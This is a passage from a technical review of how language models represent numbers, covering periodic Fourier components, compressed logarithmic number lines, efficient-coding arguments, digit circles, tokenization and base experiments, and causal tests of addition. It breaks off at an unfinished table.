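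The warning is compatible with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, who derive the waves from a smooth decline in co-occurrence with distance. It weakens any argument that infers a periodic mechanism inside the model from a wave or loop in a plot. Comparison with shuffled labels does not resolve the problem, because smooth data with no periodic source would also fit far better in the right order than in a random one. December's position next to January is better evidence that the months form a ring, since smoothness along a line would leave the two ends apart.

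Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, faced the same objection when they found a helix in networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. They note that in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. Their first reply is that the network kept most of its accuracy when they retained only the leading components. This shows that those components carry useful information, but the leading components of smooth data would too. Their second reply is stronger, because the components also separated even from odd proton numbers, and smoothness does not produce an alternation from one integer to the next.

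The number embeddings of language models can pass a similar test. A suitable control is a set of artificial vectors whose similarity declines with distance as it does in the real embeddings, but with no decimal preference. In the illustration, these vectors have a power of 0.26 at period 10, compared with 5.26 for the full kernel. A sharp peak at period 2, 5 or 10 is therefore not a phantom oscillation, whatever its source.

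The period of 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is less secure. The smooth term alone gives a power of 17.6 at period 111, 15.5 at period 100 and 13.8 at period 91. A circle with period 100 fitted to vectors containing only this term would capture considerable variance, even though nothing in them repeats every hundred integers. Showing that the period reflects the hundreds would require finding more power at period 100 than at the periods on either side.

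## Ordered and compressed number lines

An ordered representation has a direction along which the position of a number, $\phi(n)$, always rises with $n$, so it can show which of two numbers is larger. A circle of period 10 cannot show this, because it puts 10 and 910 at the same point.

Number lines with the same order can have different spacing. If $\phi(n) = n$, the line is evenly spaced, and the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 910 to 920. If $\phi(n) = \log n$, the length of a step depends on the ratio between its endpoints, so the step from 10 to 20 is about 63 times as long as the step from 910 to 920. Curves of the form $n^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, lie between these two cases. A smaller $\beta$ packs large numbers more tightly, and the spacing is nearly logarithmic when $\beta$ is close to zero. Psychologists use the logarithmic version to explain Weber's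 law, by which the smallest difference people notice between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size.

### Evidence for compression

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models prompts that repeat numbers, in the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They used the integers from 1 to 20 and groups of forty around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. In five of the six models, the numbers fell almost perfectly in order along the first principal component, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41.

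To measure the spacing, they estimated the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows from one power of ten to the next. This factor is 10 for even spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing. The estimates ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model. Even at 1.33, position on the line grows only as $n^{0.12}$, so all of these lines are strongly compressed, and those with factors below 1 are more compressed than a logarithm.

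The groups also differ in how many digits their numbers have. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, these strings also formed an ordered, compressed line, with rank correlations of 0.89. This line explained only about half as much of the variance as the line for numbers did, so length does not fully explain the result for numbers. But a model that has to repeat a string could produce much of this pattern just by tracking the string's length.

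The Weber's law study separated a number's size from its digit count more directly. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number, and compared all 325 distances between them. In the later half of the layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, differences in $\log n$ always predicted the distances better than differences in $n$. In the best layers of Llama, differences in $\log n$ explained 83 to 88% of the variance in distances, and differences in $n$ explained 14 to 32%. Cacioli also estimated the separate contributions of size and digit count, and found that log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance and digit count for 8 to 15%.

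This is good evidence for compression, but weak evidence for or against circular representations. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of 10, which all fall at the same point on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which never happened.

### A linear probe for a logarithm

The probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* predict $\log_2 x$, not $x$. "Linearly" describes how the probe reads the hidden state and does not imply that the numbers are evenly spaced. A logarithmic number line would allow a linear probe to recover $\log_2 x$, so the paper need not contradict these findings, although Cacioli presents it as the opposite conclusion.

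The high correlations in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* are also less impressive than they look. The test numbers have 2 to 10 digits, with equally many of each length, so a probe that detected only the number of digits would explain about 99% of the variance in $\log_2 x$. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions clustered by length. By layer 10 they followed the individual values closely, although the probe came within 1% of the correct value for fewer than half of the numbers in every layer.

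In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) also trained probes to predict logarithms. Their best probes for Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. The lower figure depends on the fixed format of the prompts. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary decimals. The model may therefore represent size along somewhat different directions in different contexts.

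A probe can also create the spacing seen along its direction. Cacioli's regression had 4,096 coordinates for only 26 numbers, and it fitted perfectly in every layer. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced principal components with a method fitted to the numbers, the growth factor in Mistral-7B rose from 1.05 to 14.87, which is higher than even spacing would give. Distances between whole vectors, or components found without using the numbers as a target, are better evidence of how a model spaces numbers.

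### How frequency could produce a logarithm

Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a model with limited capacity might reasonably devote more of it to small numbers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) develop this idea into a derivation by adapting a standard argument from neuroscience.

Suppose that $\phi(n)$ runs along a line of length 1, and that anything reading the position makes errors of typical size $\sigma$. Near $n$, the number of levels it can tell apart is proportional to $\phi'(n)/\sigma$, where $\phi'(n)$ is the spacing between neighbouring integers. If $p(n)$ is the frequency of $n$, the goal is to maximize the expected logarithm of this discriminability,

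$$\int p(n)\,\log\frac{\phi'(n)}{\sigma}\,dn, \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \int \phi'(n)\,dn = 1 .$$

Adding a little length near $n$ improves the total at a rate of $p(n)/\phi'(n)$. In the best arrangement this rate is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving length from one place to another would improve the total. The spacing $\phi'(n)$ is therefore proportional to the frequency $p(n)$.

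If frequency is proportional to $1/n$ from 1 to 1,000, adding up the spacing gives

$$\phi(n) = \frac{\ln n}{\ln 1000} .$$

The number 10 then sits a third of the way along the line and 100 two thirds of the way, because the ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each contain the same share of the numbers in the text.

### The same text with a different goal

The result depends on what the line is supposed to achieve. Suppose the goal is instead to minimize the squared error in $n$. A reading error of $\sigma$ on the line becomes an error of $\sigma/\phi'(n)$ in the number, so the quantity to minimize is

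$$\int p(n)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\phi'(n)^2}\,dn .$$

Extra length near $n$ now helps in proportion to $p(n)/\phi'(n)^3$. Setting this benefit equal everywhere makes the spacing $\phi'(n)$ proportional to the cube root of the frequency $p(n)$. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, credits this rule to Panter and Dite, who found it for choosing the levels of a digitized signal. If frequency is proportional to $1/n$, spacing falls as $n^{-1/3}$ and position grows as $n^{2/3}$.

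More generally, if the penalty is the error raised to the power $q$, the position of $n$ grows as $n^{q/(1+q)}$. The table shows where 10 and 100 would sit on a line from 1 to 1,000, with the same $1/n$ frequencies throughout.

| Goal | Position grows as | Place of 10 | Place of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected log discriminability | $\log n$ | 33% | 67% |
| Lowest square root of error | $n^{1/3}$ | 13% | 40% |
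| Lowest absolute error | $n^{1/2}$ | 7% | 29% |
| Lowest squared error | $n^{2/3}$ | 4% | 21% |
| Even spacing, for comparison | $n$ | 1% | 10% |

*Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) cites a result for codes with a limit on entropy, roughly the average number of bits they use, instead of on length. For these codes, minimizing relative error gives a logarithmic scale however often each number occurs, so the scale comes from the goal and not from the text.

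Evidence from neuroscience does not single out one goal either. A classic recording of fly vision long served as evidence for spacing proportional to frequency, but Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed it and found that minimizing the square root of the error fits better. Manning, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality*, found that precision follows frequency more closely in early visual areas of macaques than in a later one. The logarithmic goal has some appeal for language models because training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the next token, but nobody has shown that this training goal reduces to one for placing numbers on a line of fixed length.

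The frequencies are also uncertain. Cacioli counted six million integers in web text and found that frequency falls as $n^{-0.77}$. Under the logarithmic goal, position then grows as $n^{0.23}$, which puts 10 at 18% of the line. Dorogovtsev and colleagues' web page counts fall as $n^{-1.3}$ for non-round numbers, which would put 10 at 57%. Cacioli's fit to the distances gave an exponent of about 0.01 rather than 0.23, so the models compress numbers more than the frequency rule would predict from Cacioli's counts.

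Frequency could also produce a logarithm more directly, without the assumption of limited room. By the earlier argument about output scores, the output vectors have to reproduce $\log p_n$ where the context gives no hint. If $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-a}$, then $\log p_n = -a\log n$ plus a constant, so the output vectors have to form a logarithmic line along one direction, whatever the value of $a$. However, this line would be ordered by frequency rather than by numerical value, so 100 would sit far from 99 and 101.

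One of Cacioli's controls suggests that this direct effect is small in the hidden states. Among 26 nouns about as frequent as the numbers, distances barely followed frequency, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.17. The control does not rule out the argument about limited room, which explains only the spacing of numbers that are already in order. Testing that argument would require training models on text with altered number frequencies and checking whether the spacing changes.

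### Variability along the line

The derivations assume that errors are equally large everywhere on the line. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) measured a related quantity, how much the vector for each number varies between sentences, using the same 26 numbers and five sentences. It measured this variation instead of random noise because a model always produces the same hidden state for the same text.

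Along the main direction of the number line, this variability fell as numbers grew. It was proportional to about $n^{-0.19}$ in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, $n^{-0.21}$ in Mistral 7B and $n^{-0.09}$ in the base version of Llama. With an exponent of −0.19, the variability at 1,000 is about a quarter of that at 1. In humans and other animals, variability grows in proportion to magnitude, an exponent of 1.

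The contrast is partly due to units. The human exponent of 1 describes errors measured in the number itself. On a logarithmic line, a step of fixed length is a fixed percentage of $n$, so constant variability along the line would produce errors proportional to $n$. An exponent of −0.19 along such a line corresponds to errors that grow as $n^{0.81}$. The models therefore differ from humans, but their variability in these units still rises with magnitude. The decline in variability is also much weaker across the whole vector. After Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence, the exponents were between −0.005 and −0.009, so variability was almost constant.

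The correlation between variability and each number's frequency in the corpus was about 0.84. Cacioli suggests that common numbers have more varied representations because they appear in more varied contexts. This is plausible, but frequency and size are so closely related in this set of numbers that the correlation cannot separate their effects. Comparing numbers of similar size but very different frequency, such as 100 and 101, would be more informative.

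If reading errors followed the same pattern, the logarithmic goal would give the same spacing, because $\log(\phi'/\sigma) = \log \phi' - \log \sigma$ and only $\log \phi'$ depends on the spacing. With squared error, position would grow as $n^{0.54}$ instead of $n^{0.67}$, leaving less room for large numbers.

### A line and circles in one vector

The generalized helix already combines an evenly spaced line with circles, and the line can just as well be compressed. With one circle of period 10 and radius $r$, the vector could be

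$$h(n) = \phi(n)\,u + r\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)v + r\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)w ,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Projecting onto $u$ gives the line, and projecting onto $v$ and $w$ gives the circle. The squared distance between two numbers is the sum of a part from each:

$$\|h(m)-h(n)\|^2 = \bigl(\phi(m)-\phi(n)\bigr)^2 + 4r^2\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi(m-n)}{10}\right).$$

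The line does not even need a coordinate of its own, since the slow waves that come from co-occurrence can add up to one.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a small example of this arrangement for the numbers 1 to 9 in Qwen2.5-Math. The direction for size was 88.8° from the direction separating odd from even numbers, but only 68.8° from the direction separating primes from composites. This makes sense because the odd and even numbers both average 5, while the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. The prime direction therefore includes some information about size.

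### Why studies find different dominant patterns

The part of such a vector that looks dominant depends on which numbers researchers test. For example, with $\phi(n) = \ln n$ and an invented radius of 0.5, the same formula gives very different results for three sets of numbers.

| Numbers tested | Variance from the line | Variance from the circle | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 values in the Weber's law study | 3.38 | 0.18 | 95% |
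| Every integer from 1 to 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Every integer from 100 to 199 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 14% |

A wide range with mostly round numbers favours the line, while a narrow range of consecutive integers favours the circle.

The effect of digit count can also be easier to see in a narrow range. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models on ranges around 10 and 100. For the numbers from 4 to 20, $\log n$ alone predicted the order of the distances in Llama 3 8B with a rank correlation of up to 0.92. For 70 to 130, the highest correlation was 0.44, and it rose to 0.68 when Cacioli added a fixed extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of 100. The logarithm changes by only 0.62 between 70 and 130, compared with 6.9 between 1 and 1,000, so the jump at 100 is much more prominent in the narrow range.

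The change from two digits to three explains that jump better than the frequency of 100 does. The rule that spacing follows frequency predicts a jump at 100, which is far more common than 99, but it also predicts a smaller one at other round numbers, such as 150. When Cacioli added the same extra distance at 150, the average correlation in Llama rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.32 at 100.

The results also depend on the method of analysis. The first few principal components can miss the decimal circles, as in the illustration with a thousand integers. Rank correlation with $\log n$ tests for order and compression but cannot distinguish a logarithm from every similar curve. Numerals that share digits also tend to have similar vectors, so the distances between vectors partly reflect shared digits.

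The response patterns researchers find in single neurons can depend on how they select the neurons. Wu and colleagues recorded neuron activity in 17 models for the numbers 1 to 40. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. A method that allowed curved responses also found neurons that respond most to a number in the middle of the range. These mid-range neurons made up 43% of the 30 best-tuned neurons in Llama 3.1 70B and none of the top 30 in Qwen2.5-72B, although both models had some elsewhere.

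Number representations also depend on the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and parity place the same numbers in mostly different subspaces. The main directions for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another. A study that uses sums and one that uses sentences about quantities may therefore find different dominant patterns for the same numbers in the same model.

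## Decimal notation and tokenization as sources of the periods

Rounding, shared price endings and ordinals such as 21st and 31st all depend on the number ten. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are the divisors of ten greater than 1, and ten matters here only because people write numbers in base 10. The last digit of "47" is a property of the numeral as a string of characters, not of the quantity it names.

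In base $b$, the last digit of $n$ is $n \bmod b$. Numbers with the same last decimal digit therefore leave the same remainder when divided by 10, and so also by 2 and by 5. The numbers 47 and 57 share a last digit in decimal but not in base 8, where they are written as 57 and 71.

Suppose a model represented numbers below 1,000 only as strings, so that the inner product of two vectors was the number of positions where the digits match (with 7 written as 007). Each vector would have three parts, one per position, and each part would point in one of ten perpendicular directions, one per digit. The part for the last digit repeats every ten integers. With $N = 1000$, its Fourier power is 100 at each of the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, and a probe can read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from it. In base 12, the same construction gives the periods 12, 6, 4, 3, 12/5 and 2. Similarity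 between strings could therefore produce both the spikes and the readable remainders, even in a model with no information about which number is larger.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for individual digits in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit position, they fitted a probe that maps a hidden state to two coordinates, which should match $(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}, \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10})$ when the digit is $d$. They fitted the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral.

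They repeated this with the digits of the same numbers in other bases. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. The comparison disadvantages small bases, because a number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2 and the probes must get all of them right. But these numbers have at most four digits in every base from 7 to 12, including base 10, and none of the others in that range exceeded 12%.

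The results for the two models agree although their tokenizers differ. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token. Llama receives a number such as 375 as a single token, so it must have learned from the contexts where that token appears which digits the number contains, or at least which other numbers share those digits.

A circle for the tens digit is nearly the same as the circle of period 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The position on the digit circle stays fixed for ten integers and then jumps by 36°, while the position on the other circle moves by 3.6° at every integer, but about 97% of the stepped circle's power is at period 100. The probe could also read every tens digit correctly from a smooth circle, because it can rotate the circle until the points for 30 to 39 all lie closest to the mark for 3. The probe results therefore support decimal periods, but they do not show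 that the model stores separate digits.

Llama's errors also follow decimal notation. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A helix that represents a number's last digit precisely but its size only roughly would produce such errors too, but the results of their second task are harder to explain that way. When two numbers differed in only one digit, Llama correctly identified the larger one 94% of the time if they differed in the last digit, 97% if they differed in the tens and 92% if they differed in the hundreds. If it compared positions on a number line, telling 121 from 821 should be much easier than telling 121 from 128.

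One experiment tested whether Llama uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotating one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10. Rotating the tens circle should therefore change the answer from 375 to 325. Llama gave the exact intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to it by a looser criterion. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed in 0.1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output, but the experiment had to enlarge the reversed part by a factor of 19, and most attempts still didn't produce the exact answer.

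One possible reason is that adding 5 to a number also switches it between odd and even. If the model has a separate period-2 component, rotating the period-10 circle leaves that component unchanged, so later layers receive contradictory information about the last digit. Levy and Geva suggest that other representations may exist, or that the model may pass on some information before layer 3.

### Similar strings and similar quantities

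Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They predicted the ratings from two distances between the integers: the difference between their logarithms and their edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are one step apart.

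Logarithmic distance and edit distance together explained 73% of the variance in the ratings on average. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. Context changed their relative contributions, but both still mattered. Edit distance alone explained 31% of the variance when the prompt marked the numbers as text with the programming expression `str()`, and 16% when it marked them as integers with `int()`.

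The ratings of Llama 3.1 70B depended much more on the characters in base 4 than in decimal. Edit distance explained 37% of the variance, up from 11% in decimal, while logarithmic distance explained 34%, down from 78%. The model may rely more on the string when the notation is unfamiliar. Longer numerals could also explain part of the change, since numbers up to 999 have up to five digits in base 4, which gives edit distance more possible values.

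Ratings are answers to a question, so they show the geometry only indirectly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compared vectors directly in 24 text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. The inputs were 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 of the models, the similarity of two vectors followed shared characters or tokens more closely than numerical distance. For pairs of integers, character similarity predicted vector similarity better than numerical closeness did in all 24 models. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, vector similarity for integer pairs had a rank correlation of 0.50 with character similarity and 0.25 with numerical closeness.

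The design probably exaggerates the gap a little. The strings "−500" and "500" are almost identical, although the numbers are 1,000 apart. Plain numerical distance may also be the wrong comparison for models that compress large numbers. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced logarithmic distance with plain distance, the explained variance fell from 73% to 57%.

Both studies show that similarity between numerals is partly similarity between strings, and the construction with matching digits shows that such a string component produces decimal periods. Neither study isolates the last digit, since 375 is one edit away from both 875 and 378.

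### Sums in place of text

Ordinary text mixes notation with rounding, prices and other uses of numbers. Fu and colleagues removed those uses by training 300-million-parameter Transformers only on program-generated sums of the form $a + b = c$, with the training signal coming only from the answer. These models have tied embeddings, so any pressure to choose the right output token acts directly on the input embeddings.

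Whether a sum involves remainders depends on how the tokenizer cuts it. Take 274,815,302 + 391,604,950, with three digits in each token. The model has to produce 666,420,252 as three tokens:

- The lowest groups give 302 + 950 = 1,252. The output token is 252, and 1 carries over.
- The middle groups give 815 + 604 + 1 = 1,420. The output token is 420, and again 1 carries over.
- The highest groups give 274 + 391 + 1 = 666.

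With $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ for the tokens in group $i$, and a carry $\gamma_i$ of 0 or 1, each output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000 .$$

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, describe addition in any base $b$ as addition modulo $b$ in each place, plus a rule for carrying. Three-digit tokens act as the digits of base 1000, so a model that uses them to add long numbers has to solve sums modulo 1000, even though its task is ordinary addition.

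The formula assumes that digits are grouped from the right, as they are with commas. The standard Llama 3 tokenizer groups them from the left, so it splits 1234 into 123 and 4. In 1234 + 5678 = 6912, the last output token is therefore 2, the sum modulo 10. Groupings like this would favour decimal periods even more directly.

When every number and every answer is a single token, nothing wraps around. Fu and colleagues point out that if no sum exceeds 999, the training examples are the same whether one reads them as addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. A model can solve this task with no periodic component at all. Let $s = a + b$, and give each possible answer $c$ the output vector $(c, c^2)$. If the final hidden state is $(2s, -1)$, the score for $c$ is

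$$2sc - c^2 = s^2 - (c - s)^2 ,$$

which is highest at $c = s$. These vectors lie on a smooth curve, and a linear probe can read almost nothing about last digits from it.

### What the sums produced

| Training sums | Tokens per number | Readable remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 digits | 1 to 3 | By 2, 5 and 10, with both optimizers |
| Up to 3 digits | 1 | None |
| Up to 6 digits, three-digit tokens | 1 or 2 | By 2, 5 and 10 |
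| Up to 6 digits, six-digit tokens | Mostly 1 | None |
| Up to 6 digits, base 15 | Not reported | By 3, 5 and 15 |
| Up to 6 digits, base 16 | Not reported | None |

On sums of up to nine digits, training with Muon and with AdamW produced nearly identical spectra, and both models learned addition smoothly. A probe for a circle of period 10 in the embeddings correctly identified the last digit of 84% of held-out numbers.

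With single-token sums, the results depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW and one seed, the model first memorized its training sums and then, after 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones. With another seed, it never solved new ones. Kappa stayed near chance throughout, even in the model that learned to solve new sums, so learning addition does not by itself force the embeddings to contain readable remainders.

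These two settings differ in more than tokenization. There are only about 500,000 sums with answers up to 999, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times, which favors memorization. The six-digit experiment is a better comparison because only the tokenizer changes. However, a six-digit tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, each of which appears much less often, and Fu and colleagues do not report whether that model learned to add.

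A cleaner test would use single-token numbers and all million pairs, with sums taken modulo 1,000. If sums modulo 1,000 cause the periods, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 should become readable. Taking sums modulo 1,111 instead should favour periods 11 and 101, since 1,111 is 11 × 101.

Another experiment confirms that the tokenization of the output matters most. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small Transformers on three-digit sums and varied the tokenization of the inputs and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer as three tokens learned quickly and reliably, whether or not they received the inputs digit by digit. These models wrote the last digit first, and a linear probe at the equals sign could recover only that digit of the answer. In models that wrote the answer as one token, probes could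 recover all three digits by the last layer, although the last digit remained the hardest to recover when each input was also a single token.

The input format also mattered, however. Among the best models with single-token answers, those given separate input digits got 98.9% of sums right, and those given each number whole got 85.3%. In the second group, 96.4% of answers had the correct hundreds digit but only 85.7% had the correct last digit, so nearly every wrong answer had a wrong last digit. Llama 3 8B shows the opposite pattern. Its wrong answers are usually off by a multiple of 10, which leaves the last digit correct. Training on single-token sums alone evidently does not reproduce this pattern, so it probably comes from the rest of Llama's training text, including longer numbers.

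### From sums modulo 1000 to periods 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues' argument does not show that sums modulo 1000 lead to periods of 2, 5 and 10. They claim that the embeddings need a high period-1000 power, $\Phi_{1000}$, to tell the possible answers apart, and that this implies power at every period that divides 1,000. But with a thousand embeddings, each remainder class modulo 1000 contains a single number, so $\Phi_{1000}/N$ is the total variance of the embeddings. High $\Phi_{1000}$ therefore means only that the vectors differ, and their power could lie entirely at other frequencies.

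Sums modulo 1000 permit remainders that are readable by a linear probe but do not force them. For example, a model could place all thousand tokens at different positions on one circle of period 1000 and add numbers modulo 1000 exactly by rotating it. This circle has no power at periods 2, 5 or 10, and an ordinary linear probe for the last digit stays at chance. A model could also keep the smooth curve from the single-token case and subtract 1000 whenever a sum reached that value.

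Training may still favour shorter periods because they tolerate larger errors. Neighbouring answers are only 0.36° apart on a circle of period 1000, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart on a circle of period 10. The last digit is also easy to learn, because in the lowest group it depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, which leaves 100 combinations instead of a million. Getting that digit right narrows the answer from 1,000 candidates to 100.

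This shortcut also exists in single-token addition, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The alternatives to circles work less well with long numbers. Without wrapping, a smooth number line is enough to solve every sum, and when there are few distinct sums, the model can memorize them. With long numbers, the number line needs an extra step and memorization is infeasible, which gives circles a relative advantage.

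### Changing the base

If notation sets the periods, a different base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in bases 10, 15 and 16. In base 15, probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly, as expected from the divisors of 15. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at apparently random frequencies, and the probes performed at chance.

They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, the remainders of a number by $p$ and by $q$ together determine its remainder by $pq$. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5. So a sum modulo 10 splits into two independent smaller sums, modulo 2 and modulo 5, and a sum modulo 15 splits into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5. A sum modulo 16 has no such split, because the only prime factor of 16 is 2. They conclude that a base-16 model has too little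 incentive to learn even the remainder by 2.

The theorem is correct, but it does not explain the result well. In any base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of its two parts is odd or even. Learning this in base 16 would halve the number of candidate answers, just as it does in base 10. However, the smaller problems in base 16 are not independent. A base-16 digit can be treated as four binary digits, each of which adds modulo 2, but carries link them, so finding the remainder after division by 4 builds on the remainder after division by 2. This dependence might make the later steps harder to learn, but it would not make the first one useless.

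The explanation also fits the decimal case poorly. With three-digit tokens, the sums are modulo 1000, which is the product of 8 and 125, each a power of a single prime, like 16. If a prime power offered no incentive to learn remainders modulo its smaller factors, the decimal model should not have learned remainders modulo 2 or 5, but it learned both.

Networks can learn such nested remainders in at least one related task. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained Transformers to find the largest number that divides two given integers. In base 2, which has no coprime factors either, the model recognized the divisors 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In base 10, it recognized 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, along with each of these multiplied by 5 or 25, and gave 5 when the right answer was 15. In base 31, which is prime, it recognized only 1 and 31. The notation again determined which divisors the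 models found, but having only one prime factor in the base did not prevent the base-2 model from learning nested remainders.

So the argument from modular sums predicts readable remainders in base 16 as well, since addition there still requires sums modulo 16 or a power of 16. The result contradicts this prediction only if the base-16 model learned to add, and Fu and colleagues do not report its accuracy. If it did learn, the result is good evidence that a model can do modular sums without linearly readable remainders. Otherwise, we can infer little from its embeddings about what successful addition requires.

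They also do not say how the tokenizer split numerals in bases 15 and 16. This matters because single-token addition in base 10 also gave random peaks and probes at chance. The size of the problem is an unlikely explanation, since three-digit groups have 3,375 possible values in base 15 and 4,096 in base 16. The first check would be to do several runs per base and report their accuracy. Testing base 8 or 9 would show whether prime powers in general behave this way.

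The base-15 result does not have these problems. Periods of 3 and 15 appeared even though the training data contained no human preference for those numbers. Arithmetic can therefore produce the same kind of geometry as text, and the notation sets the periods. When two models trained on decimal numbers both have periods 2, 5 and 10, those periods reflect the shared notation and reveal hardly anything about how the models add.

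### Number words and other scripts

English number words are decimal too, since "forty-seven" names the tens and then the units. Levy and Geva applied digit probes fitted on numerals to the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy peaked at 68.6%, at layer 14. The model's decimal structure therefore does not depend on digit characters, though it may still depend on decimal naming. The text-embedding models connect the two forms less well. Opitz and Michail found that these models' vectors barely reflect that a number word and the matching digits express the same quantity. However, whole vectors also carry everything else that distinguishes two phrases, so they can differ overall even when they match along a few directions.

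Llama 3.1 8B uses decimal components for weekdays and hours, as well as for ordinary sums and months. Feucht and colleagues also found circles of period 2, 5 and 10 when the model calculates with weekdays and hours, even though their natural periods are 7 and 24.

*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tests arithmetic in 20 scripts besides the usual digits, but each has ten digits, so the notation predicts the same periods and the scripts provide no contrast. Languages that count partly in twenties would be more informative. The French for 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", or four twenties and seventeen, and a model trained mainly on spelled-out French numbers might show some power at period 20 that English does not explain.

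The most direct experiment would rewrite every numeral in an ordinary corpus in base 12. The quantity 100 would still appear more often than 101, because the original writers preferred it, so the spikes that come from frequency should stay at 2, 5 and 10, while periods that come from notation should move to the divisors of 12. However, if each integer below 1,000 still had a single token, the model's input for those integers would not change, and the base could affect the embeddings only through longer numbers, which the tokenizer would now split at different places.

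## How pretrained models use the geometry when they add

A model trained on decimal text can have decimal circles in its vectors without using them to add. A linear probe cannot show whether the model uses them, because a probe only reads the hidden state. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

### Testing whether a model uses a structure

Suppose researchers run a model on 23 + 45 and save its hidden state at the token 23. They then run it on 31 + 45 and overwrite the state at 31 with the saved one. If the answer changes from 76 to 68, the saved state contains the information about the first number that the later layers need. This causal intervention is called activation patching. Patching a whole vector does not show which part of it matters, so researchers often patch only its projection onto a few directions, or replace the vector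 with a reconstruction from a formula.

Ablation removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. If accuracy falls, the model probably needed the component, but accuracy can also fall because the later layers receive a vector unlike any in training. In steering, researchers calculate what the hidden state should contain if the sum were, say, 6 instead of 7, write that into the model, and check whether the answer changes to match. This gives more specific evidence than ablation because random damage would rarely produce the predicted answer.

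### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, which brought its accuracy on new sums to 99.74%. They looked at how the output of each layer would change the scores of the number tokens. Some outputs raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, which narrows down the answer's size. Others raised the scores of every second, fifth or tenth number, which narrows down the answer's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10.

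To test whether the model needs both fast and slow waves, they filtered waves out of this pattern of scores. They counted waves with a period of about 10 or less as fast and all others as slow. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
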